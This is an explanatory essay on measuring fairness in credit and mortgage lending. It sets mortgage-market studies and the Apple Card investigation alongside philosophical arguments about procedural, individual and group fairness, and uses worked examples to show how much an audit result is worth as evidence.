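If the lender treats Black and white applicants differently, both methods greatly understate the gap, because some white applicants are classified as Black and some Black applicants as white. If the lender looks only at neighbourhoods, assigning people to the likelier race overstates the gap. The auditor sees the same approvals, surnames and addresses in both cases, so these data can't distinguish the two lenders. Asking even a modest sample of applicants to state their race would help.

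### How large a gap can chance explain?

Hurlin and colleagues tested credit models on the German credit data, which contain 310 women and 690 men. If a model approves about 70% of these applicants, the gap in approval rates between women and men must be roughly six percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Measures that take repayment into account rely on even less data. Only 109 of the women and 191 of the men defaulted. If a model approved about half of these defaulters, a gap of 11 percentage points between the approval rates for women and men could be due to chance.

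The result of a fairness test can also change with technical choices that seem unrelated to fairness. Hurlin and colleagues trained two decision trees without gender as an input, changing only the range of settings that the software searched. One classified 81.5% of borrowers correctly and passed the fairness tests, while the other classified 79.0% correctly and failed nearly all of them. They then tried 891 ranges of settings and found 33 trees of comparable accuracy that failed the test of equal approval rates. However, they trained and tested these models on the same 1,000 people, so the results might differ for new applicants.

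In very large samples, almost any gap in outcomes will be statistically significant. With half a million applicants in one group, five million in another, and a denial rate of about 10%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would be significant. An auditor of a large lender therefore also needs to decide how large a gap must be to matter.

Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair lender has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap.

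### Six definitions, one mortgage market

Even with excellent data, the choice of measure can change the conclusion about whether lending is fair. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) applied six definitions of fairness to 211.8 million American mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023. To see who repaid, they matched applications to servicing records for 39.3 million loans. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind in the first two years.

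The researchers also identified borderline applicants by looking for people who sent nearly identical applications to several lenders. Someone whom one lender approves and another denies is probably close to the cutoff. The data don't include names, so the researchers used an algorithm to group applications that seemed to come from the same person. Two completed loans in a group revealed a false match, because nobody can take out two first mortgages on one home. They estimated that more than 92% of the groups contained only one person's applications.

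The table compares results for Black and white applicants with those expected from a lender that approved people only on default risk. Equalized odds, one of the six fairness definitions, takes up two rows.

| Comparison | Result for Black applicants | Would a lender judging only risk generally pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rates | Higher | No |
| Default rates among borrowers | Higher: 8.3%, against 2.3% for white borrowers | No |
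| Default rates among borderline applicants | Higher | Yes |
| Approvals among people who repaid | 6 points less likely to have every application approved | No |
| Approvals among people who defaulted | About equal, with some 15% approved everywhere | No |
| Denial rates among similar applicants | Higher | No |
| Share of approvals, compared with share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly over-represented | No |

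A gap in outcomes does not by itself prove unfair treatment. A lender that judged everyone by the same standard of risk would generally still show a gap in every comparison except the one between borderline applicants. There would be a gap even between applicants who look similar to researchers, because lenders know things about applicants that researchers don't.

The borderline comparison is the best designed to detect a double standard, and it suggests that lenders were slightly more lenient towards Black applicants. But Elzayn and colleagues say this result may instead arise because lenders use models that underestimate Black borrowers' risk, as the researchers' own race-blind default model did.

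The fourth row is evidence in the other direction, since Black applicants who repaid had more trouble getting approved. This result covers only people who applied at least twice and eventually got a loan, so it leaves out people who would have repaid but whom every lender rejected, and they may have suffered most. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that outcomes are systematically worse for Black Americans, but that the data don't show whether lenders' decisions are unfair.

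State rankings also vary across the six definitions. No state ranks among the ten best or the ten worst on all six. Missouri, though, does worse than ten other states under every definition.

### Similar applicants, similar decisions?

Bhutta and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether lenders treated applicants with the same risk differently because of race. They studied nearly 9 million applications for 30-year home loans. All had gone through underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which buy or insure most American mortgages. The software, which can't use the applicant's race or neighbourhood, recommends whether to approve a loan, but the lender makes the final decision.

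The raw gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants was about 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points among applicants with the same software recommendation, and to 2 points once the researchers also accounted for credit score, debts, size of the loan relative to the home's value, income, lender, place and month. For Hispanic applicants, the gap fell from 3.1 points to 1. A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, which also used detailed data, found a gap of about 8 points for the two groups together.

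The researchers then checked the remaining gap against the software's recommendations. Among applicants who looked identical in the data, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white ones. Since it couldn't use race, its recommendations must have reflected other differences, such as savings, that the researchers couldn't see. Lenders could have been responding to the same differences. The software's unexplained gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation is weaker for them.

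Stricter lenders also had larger unexplained gaps, and the least strict had almost none. Bhutta and colleagues take this as further evidence of unseen risk, partly because the stricter lenders' loans performed better. The evidence is not decisive, because a lender that denies more people also has more opportunities to deny them unfairly.

This is good evidence that unequal treatment explains only a small part of the raw gap in denials, but it doesn't show that the whole process was fair. The researchers left out people who withdrew or never completed an application, and they found signs that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service. They also held factors constant without asking whether lenders were justified in using all of them.

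The size of the gap depends heavily on which factors are controlled for. In the data that Elzayn and colleagues used, the gap in denials was more than six times as large under some sets of controls as under others. Controlling for the applicant's county made the gap smaller, but if lenders avoid certain areas because of who lives there, this control hides unfair treatment.

### Equal risk, different prices

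Price gaps are easier to interpret in one part of the mortgage market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee many mortgages against default and charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers who fall in the same ranges on both measures, so credit risk doesn't explain why one is charged a higher interest rate than the other.

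Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this feature of the market and found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than others with equal risk, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The paper estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year. Their 2019 working paper of the same title had estimated $765 million, with rates 0.079 percentage points higher on home purchase loans and 0.036 points higher on refinancing.

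Online lenders had price gaps similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps in some periods on FHA loans. Automation therefore did not reliably remove the gaps.

An interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, however, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as points, to get a lower rate. Hollier's *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (2020) reports that Federal Reserve economists found Black and Hispanic borrowers had rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher but paid less in points, which offset the difference.

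Later estimates that include fees still differ. For a $200,000 loan, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black borrowers paid about $1 a month more in interest and $40 more in upfront fees, or roughly $400 over 30 years. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation study estimated that they paid $1,583 more for a conventional home-purchase loan of that size and $542 more for an FHA loan, as CU Times reported in *Expanded HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities Persist in Mortgage Lending* (2022). The studies covered different years and used different controls. A small price gap among similar borrowers seems likely, but its size is uncertain, and these figures don't show whether lenders quoted Black borrowers higher prices or Black borrowers shopped around less.

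### The Apple Card complaints

The man who complained about his wife's Apple Card limit compared two outcomes within one household. Other customers reported similar gaps, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer.

In March 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination. It had examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in New York, and women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. Many people who complained had assumed that spouses who share finances should get the same terms. But a lender looks at each person's own credit record, and someone who mainly uses a card in their spouse's name may have much less credit history. The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

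The couples' complaints were a good reason to investigate, but they were weak evidence of what the investigation would find. They came from couples with unusually large gaps in outcomes, and two people who share a home and an income can have different credit records. The department's comparison was much stronger evidence, but the department accepted those records as they stood. If a wife's record is thin because the family's accounts were in her husband's name, it may be a poor predictor of whether she would repay.

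Caro and colleagues note that Regulation B, a US credit rule, requires lenders to consider information showing that an applicant's credit history doesn't reflect their creditworthiness.

### Where the differences in risk come from

The studies of similar applicants treat credit scores, debts and incomes as facts about the borrower, but past discrimination may have helped produce those facts. If an employer refuses to promote someone because of race, that person may earn less, miss a payment and end up with a lower credit score. A lender may then treat that person the same as anyone else with that score, but the studies don't measure the unfairness that lowered it.

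Bhutta and colleagues accept this, and say that unequal treatment elsewhere accounts for at least part of the differences in risk. Caro and colleagues point to redlining, the federally supported practice of marking certain neighbourhoods as unfit for loans. Descendants of its victims have less wealth than their peers, so they have smaller down payments and less money to fall back on if they lose a job.

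Base rates also change with the economy. Elzayn and colleagues found that Black borrowers' default rate was 2 to 13 percentage points higher than white borrowers', depending on the year, and that the gap widened sharply during the financial crisis and the pandemic. A lender that uses old repayment records to predict future risk may therefore treat the effects of a crisis as a lasting difference between groups.

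A raw approval gap is still not good evidence that a particular lender treated applicants unfairly, because the lender may have had no part in creating the differences behind it. Explaining the gap by credit scores is also limited evidence of fair treatment, because it shows how the gap arose at the lender but not whether the scores fairly measure what each person could repay.

### Unequal accuracy

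Comparing approval rates can also fail to reveal a harm that the lender does cause. Caro and colleagues imagine a lender that uses a highly accurate score for one group and flips a coin for the other. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay, and the accurate score makes no mistakes.

| | Accurate score | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 500 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
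| Approved, though they would default | 0 | 250 |

The approval gap is zero, but the second group is worse off. Caro and colleagues call this differential validity and measure it mainly with equal opportunity.

Credit scores contain more random error for racial and ethnic minorities because their credit files are thinner. Some of their scores are too high and others too low. These errors can persist because they affect who gets a loan, and those loans supply the data for the next model.

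Unequal accuracy might help explain the two conflicting results from the mortgage market. If scores are noisy for a group with a higher average risk and lenders don't adjust for the noise, they will turn away many of the group's good borrowers, and the applicants they approve near the cutoff will default more often than expected. Black applicants who repaid did have more trouble getting approved, and borderline Black applicants defaulted more often. Elzayn and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the same pattern could have other causes.

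Reducing the errors can widen the approval gap, so Caro and colleagues want regulators to weigh the two harms openly. They simulated a lender that could add any one of 81 new features to its model. Many of the features widened the gap in approvals but narrowed the gap in accuracy. Under their proposal, a lender could use a new feature if

$$\Delta_{\text{approval gap}} \le \lambda \times (\text{reduction in accuracy gap}),$$

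where the regulator chooses the weight $\lambda$. A feature that adds 0.5 points to the approval gap and takes 1.2 points off the accuracy gap would be acceptable with a weight of 0.5, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. With a weight of zero, which is how they describe current practice, it would not.

The simulation shows that the conflict can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose how the invented features related to group and default. The proposal also requires repayment data for rejected applicants to calculate the accuracy gap. Choosing $\lambda$ is a judgement about how bad each harm is, which no data can supply.

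### Comparisons that carry more weight

The most direct way to compare like with like is to resubmit an application with only the applicant's race changed. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang did this with real mortgage applications and several language models, as Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Differences in risk can't explain that result. But a model that isn't given race would pass this test every time, even if it had inferred race from other features.

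For such a model, the auditor has to compare different people who are similar in the ways that matter. Elzayn and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ian Ayres's rule that a test for disparate treatment should account for anything that plausibly influenced the decision, while a test for disparate impact should account only for factors with a plausible business justification. Reporting the gap under several sets of controls also helps, because a gap that barely changes is harder to dismiss than one that shrinks to a sixth of its size.

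Auditors can learn more from approvals and defaults together than from either alone. Suppose members of group B are approved less often than similar members of group A. If B's borrowers near the cutoff also default less often than A's, the lender is probably holding B to a tougher standard, and unseen risk is a poor explanation for the gap. If they default more often, the lender may have seen risks that are missing from the auditor's data, or its scores may be less accurate for B. American mortgages fit this second pattern for Black applicants, so the approval gap is weak evidence of a tougher standard, though it could also reflect less accurate scores.

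Repayment by people whom the lender would normally reject is even better evidence. In the trial described earlier, 80% of B's short-history applicants would repay, more than the 75% the lender requires. The lender could no longer defend the rejections by saying these applicants fell short of its standard, and it would have a strong reason to look for something like the rent records.

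## Does fairness lie in how the decision is made or in what it does?

Fairness seems to depend on both. Suppose two lenders each require a long credit history. One chose the rule because it predicts default, and the other chose it to keep group B out. They approve the same people, so if the second lender is less fair, the difference must lie in how it reached its decisions. But the first lender has honest motives and a group-blind model, and it still turns away 960 people in B who would have repaid. Their complaint is about the result.

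Someone who defends process audits may be claiming that fairness consists in a sound process, so that a lender with a sound process has met every requirement of fairness. Or they may be claiming that a sound process is evidence of fairness, whatever fairness consists in. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* explains the difference with a murder weapon. A suspect's fingerprints on the weapon are evidence of guilt, but guilt doesn't consist in leaving fingerprints, because a murderer can wear gloves, and an innocent person's fingerprints can be on a knife that the murderer stole from them.

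The first claim is plausible for a few rules, such as the ban on using race. The second is plausible for process audits generally, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often fair models pass compared with unfair ones. Nearly all models of both kinds may pass a review of the feature list.

### Is a loan decision like a trial?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, if equal slices of cake are fair, having the person who cuts the cake take the last slice ensures that the slices are equal. Imperfect procedural justice has the standard but no sure procedure. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, but even a trial without procedural errors sometimes convicts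 the innocent. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely enter a series of fair bets, the resulting winnings are fair because of how people got them.

Lending looks most like a trial. The standard for a correct decision is whether the applicant would repay, and no model can predict this with certainty. The comparison counts against the view that fairness is only a matter of process, because a trial can follow every rule and still unjustly convict an innocent person.

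The standard is only partly independent of the lender, though, because the lender decides what counts as default, and the interest rate it charges can affect whether someone defaults. The standard also doesn't determine how much risk a lender should accept. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gets a loan from a lender that requires 75% but not from one that requires 90%, even if both lenders estimate that chance correctly.

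A lender may have money for 100 loans but 200 equally safe applicants, or two models that predict repayment equally well but approve different people. Expected repayment then gives the lender no reason to prefer one set of borrowers, so lending becomes more like a lottery, and the way the lender chooses matters in itself.

Parts of the process matter even when the result is right. If a court convicts a guilty defendant without a hearing, the defendant still has a complaint. So does a woman whom a lender rejects for being a woman, even if she is a bad credit risk.

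### Alike in what respect?

An old principle says that a decision-maker should treat like cases alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a condition on models, now known as individual fairness. One of their motivating examples was a credit card company that used a tracking network's data on visitors to its website to decide which cards to show them. For any two people $x$ and $y$, the condition is

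$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $d$ is how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ is how different the model's treatment of them is. For a simple approval, $D$ is the difference between their chances of getting the loan. Two applicants who are 0.1 apart may therefore have approval chances at most 10 percentage points apart.

Individual fairness is appealing because it protects each person, not just group averages. A lender that chooses carefully among applicants in group A can equalise approval rates by picking members of group B at random. Individual fairness forbids this because a good borrower in B would then have a much lower chance of a loan than a similar one in A.

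If $d$ is the difference between two people's chances of repaying, the condition rules out an ordinary cutoff of 75%, because the cutoff always approves someone at 76% and never approves someone at 74%. To favor applicants who are more likely to repay, a lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with the chance of repayment, which would leave many decisions to luck. But the condition never requires a lender to treat different people differently, so a lender can also satisfy it by approving everyone or rejecting everyone.

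Dwork and colleagues admit that obtaining $d$ is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, relays an older criticism that the principle is empty until someone says which similarities count.

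The lender that requires a long history treats like cases alike if "alike" means having similar credit histories, but not if it means having similar chances of repaying. Someone in B with a short history has an 80% chance of repaying, which is closer to the 95% of B's long-history applicants than to the 60% of A's short-history applicants. The lender nevertheless groups that person with A's short-history applicants and rejects them all.

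Some people think consistency is not enough and that applicants should be judged on their own circumstances, not on how similar people behaved in the past. Binns calls this individual justice and points out that no scoring model can provide it, even one that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition, because a model gives the same score to everyone with the same features. This is a good argument for letting rejected applicants give more information to a human reviewer, but not for having loan officers make every decision, because they generalise too, and less consistently.

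### Judging people by their group

Another position is that lenders should never classify people by race, sex or another protected characteristic. The case for this is clearest with the lender that used both history and group, which approved short-history applicants in B and rejected those in A, including 360 people who would have repaid. Those 360 would have got loans if they had been in B. They didn't choose their group, and they can't control how other people in it repay.

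On this view, a feature review checks directly for the most obvious form of unfairness, but it can still miss a proxy such as the phone-and-weekend pair.

The main objection is that ignoring groups can also penalize people for how others behave. The group-blind lender rejected B's short-history applicants because it averaged them with A's, who repay less often. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) argues that using a protected characteristic can make a model both fairer and more accurate. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones, and a model given each defendant's race could count housing only where it is informative. However, Hellman's legal argument for allowing this concerns the US Constitution, and Regulation B is much more restrictive for lenders.

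*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives a simple example of the conflict between scoring people accurately and ignoring their group. Everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The coins have no labels, so the only way to give each person an accurate score is to use their room. If fairness can't require both, Hedden would give up the requirement to ignore groups.

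More information can sometimes remove the dilemma, as the rent records did. If a lender can get such records at a reasonable cost, the objection to blind models becomes an argument for better features. Otherwise, the lender has to choose between the complaints of A's 360 and B's 960, and the number of people in each group doesn't settle which complaint is more serious.

### Adding to old wrongs

On a third view, fairness depends on what a decision does to people who are already disadvantaged. Hellman's version concerns "compounding injustice". If victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that holds past abuse against a prisoner may be predicting accurately, but it is using a wrong done to the prisoner as a reason to keep them in prison. Similarly, a lender may compound an injustice, even if its prediction is accurate, by charging someone more because of a missed payment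 that resulted from an employer's discrimination.

A refusal can also make the next refusal more likely. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure how much a rejected applicant would have to change to get approved. If one applicant needs $200 more income and another needs $400, the second has to make a bigger change, although both were refused. In their mortgage data, rejected women would have had to change more than rejected men, even when the model met standard outcome measures. Penalising this gap during training cut it by more than half, with modest changes in the predictions. A version that allowed for the effect of one feature on another cut it by over 90% but increased the lender's losses.

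An ordinary outcome audit would miss this gap because it covers only the decision. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, wants researchers to also study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. Kasy objects that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, since they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit.

It is hard to say how much of the harm from past discrimination one lender should put right. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that is hard on poor drivers. A city could exempt them, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Likewise, a government could compensate the victims of past discrimination and leave lenders to predict risk accurately. Hedden accepts that such remedies are often politically infeasible, and that there may then be good reason to change a model that is itself fair.

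Past injustice gives lenders a strong reason to look for records that correct a misleading picture of an applicant, such as rent payments by someone with no credit history. It is a weaker reason to ignore a real risk of default, because a borrower who defaults usually ends up worse off than before taking the loan.

### Why do the groups differ?

These positions are often divided into individual fairness and group fairness. The two seem to conflict because a lender that narrows a gap in approvals between groups will sometimes treat two similar applicants differently. Binns argues that the real disagreement is about why the groups differ.

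Binns imagines a bank whose records show men repaying more often than women. The bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men who missed deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it regards these causes as unjust, it can express that belief through a group measure, by aiming for equal approval rates, or through an individual measure, by adjusting women's records before judging which applicants are similar. If it thinks the difference comes from people's own choices, it can also express that belief through either kind of measure.

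| What the bank believes about the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects people's choices | Compare records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| It reflects unjust conditions | Compare records after adjusting for group | Equal approval rates |

The conflict is therefore between the rows of the table. A man who loses a loan to a woman with a weaker record may object to either measure in the second row. Binns is right that calling one measure "individual" doesn't make it neutral, but the bank in the example has two different problems. If clerks overlooked men's late payments, the records are wrong, and correcting them should improve the bank's predictions. The other problem is unpredictable expenses, which may make someone more likely to default even if their cause is unjust. Ignoring them would cost the bank money and leave some women with loans they can't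 repay. Adjusting for group would also offend anyone who thinks lenders should never classify by sex. Binns's argument clears up a confusion about measures but doesn't resolve that moral disagreement.

### Coins and borrowers

If fairness meant meeting some outcome measure, every fair model would meet it. Hedden tests this with a case in which nobody could be treating anyone unfairly. Each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the algorithm uses the label to predict heads if that chance is above one half.

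Room A has twelve coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight with a 12.5% chance. Room B has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, ten people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among those who get heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
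| Predicted heads, among those who get tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

If heads stands for repayment, the algorithm fails equal approval rates, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It fails ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, even though the base rates are the same. It satisfies only calibration, because a given label means the same thing in both rooms. Room B does worse only because its coins are harder to predict.

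Hertweck and three coauthors reply that predictions about people are morally different from predictions about coins, an argument Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. A coin's label gives that coin's own chances, while a credit model estimates one person's risk from the behaviour of others. Fleisher doesn't think this successfully defends the measures, because the labels could be based on the past behaviour of coins made in the same batch and the case would be just as fair.

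Others doubt that even calibration is necessary. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the top score for lead paint, because removing the paint is fairly cheap and poisoning is terrible. Black owners' houses are more likely to contain lead, so the same score means a different risk for each group, yet nobody has a reasonable complaint. In a related case that Fleisher takes from another philosopher, a credit score overestimates the risk of Black applicants, but only those so safe that they all get loans anyway. That case works only for approvals, because a lender that prices by risk would overcharge these applicants. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in hiring, and asks why algorithms should be different.

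Calibration is not enough for fairness either. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone to avoid lending to Black people, and the score would still be calibrated if Black and white residents of each postcode defaulted at similar rates.

A few philosophers would keep the measures as requirements, but each only in its own context. Fleisher thinks this fails too, because a context can contain exceptions. For example, a school with a cash programme for students at risk of dropping out could fairly give the money to everyone, or direct more of it to students from a group it had wronged, even though equal error rates might seem essential for such a programme.

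These examples are a convincing objection to defining fairness by a particular statistic. They are a much weaker objection to using the statistics as evidence, and Hedden says that failing one of the other measures may still be some evidence of unfairness. Chance put people in the two rooms, whereas history helped determine which group of borrowers has thin credit files, so a gap in lending is less likely to have arisen without unfairness.

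### Errors as a warning

Hellman defends this more modest use of error rates. She argues that calibration bears on what we should believe about someone, whereas fairness is mostly about what we do, which also depends on how harmful the mistakes would be. A doctor who thinks a baby very probably doesn't have rabies will still treat the baby, because untreated rabies is fatal. Hellman therefore asks whether the balance between a model's two kinds of mistake is the same in each group.

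In group A, the lender that requires a long history rejects 21.3% of the people who would repay and approves 22.6% of those who would default, so the two error rates are almost equal. In group B, it rejects 55.8% of the repayers and approves 14.3% of the defaulters, so the first rate is nearly four times the second. It looks as though the lender worries much more about losses when the applicant belongs to B.

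In fact it applies one rule to everybody. Hellman concedes that the ratio can mislead in this way, because it also depends on how risk is spread within each group. (In Hedden's room A, the rate of false heads predictions is three times the rate of false tails predictions, while in room B the two rates are equal.) Hellman calls the disparity "not constitutive of unfairness" but a reason to suspect it. An auditor who finds such a disparity should check whether the data are less accurate for one group and whether they carry forward an earlier injustice. With this lender, the first check would find a problem, because a short history means different things in groups A and B.

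*On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) makes the stronger claim that a model can be unjust because it predicts less well for people who are already disadvantaged, whatever anyone does with its predictions. A model is just in this sense only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. In Hedden's rooms, the gap in performance is unavoidable, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake, so Lazar and Stone see no injustice there either.

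If group B is disadvantaged in the relevant way, the long-history lender fails their test. Rent records would help it find more of the good borrowers in both groups, so it could improve its predictions for B without worsening those for A.

Hellman is more doubtful that lower accuracy wrongs a group. She imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge better than men's, and says that its fairness to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their marks. That is reasonable for exams, where a mark that is too high usually does its owner no harm. In lending, errors in either direction can hurt applicants, because one person misses a loan they would have repaid and another gets a loan they can't afford. Lazar and Stone therefore have the better argument, although they leave "disproportionate" undefined, which a regulator would have to quantify.

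They also want to keep the justice of predictions separate from the justice of decisions. They fear that engineers will otherwise adjust predictions, without authorisation, to bring about their own idea of a just society. The separation is harder to maintain at an online lender, where the same company builds the model, sets the cutoff and collects the interest.

### What a pass is worth

Fleisher proposes that an auditor first decide which moral reasons matter in a given setting, then ask what results a fair model would produce there.

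Some invented figures show how much the two audits can differ as evidence. Suppose everyone agrees on a standard of fairness, and 30% of lending models violate it. A feature check passes 90% of the unfair models and 99% of the fair ones. An outcome audit fails 80% of the unfair models and 40% of the fair ones, perhaps because base rates often differ. The probability that a model is unfair, given that it has passed, is

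$$\Pr(\text{unfair} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfair}) \times 0.3}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfair}) \times 0.3 + \Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{fair}) \times 0.7}.$$

For the feature check this is $0.27 / (0.27 + 0.693)$, or 28%. The table gives every result for 1,000 models.

| | Unfair models | Fair models | Probability that such a model is unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 300 | 700 | 30% |
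| Pass the feature check | 270 | 693 | 28% |
| Fail the feature check | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| Pass the outcome audit | 60 | 420 | 12.5% |
| Fail the outcome audit | 240 | 280 | 46% |

Passing the feature check barely changes the probability that a model is unfair. Failing it is strong evidence of unfairness, but only 37 models in 1,000 fail. Passing the outcome audit cuts the probability of unfairness by more than half, but a model that fails is still slightly more likely to be fair than unfair. An auditor who treated every failed outcome audit as proof of discrimination would wrongly accuse 280 lenders.

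A process check becomes more informative if it catches more of the unfair models without failing many more of the fair ones. It could test whether the features together reveal group membership, and whether each one predicts repayment within each group. If this deeper check failed 60% of unfair models and 10% of fair ones, a pass would lower the probability of unfairness to 16%, and a failure would raise it to 72%. For a pass to be as reassuring as a pass on the outcome audit, the check would have to catch 70% of the unfair models. Measures of consistent reasoning might help, if auditors could first establish how often fair models fail them.

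Better background knowledge would improve the outcome audit in the same way. If it let the auditor exclude gaps that have an innocent explanation, so that only 10% of fair models failed, a failure would raise the probability of unfairness to 77%.

The figures also assume that lenders don't prepare for the test. If every lender learns which features reviewers dislike and removes them, unfair models will pass as often as fair ones, and a pass will leave the probability at 30%. Outcome audits have the same weakness, which Fleisher calls "news management". The long-history lender could reject, at random, 600 of the 1,400 people it now approves in group A. It would then approve 40% of each group. Among people who would repay, it would approve about 45% in A and 44% in B. The audit would find almost no difference between the groups, even though no more people in B would get loans than before.

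The agreed standard matters as much as any of these rates. If fairness meant only that a model doesn't use a protected characteristic as a feature, the same review of the feature list might catch 95% of unfair models, because it checks directly for such features. A pass would then lower the probability that the model is unfair from 30% to about 2%. If the standard also counted the 960 good borrowers whom the lender turned away, a second review of the list would add almost no evidence of fairness.
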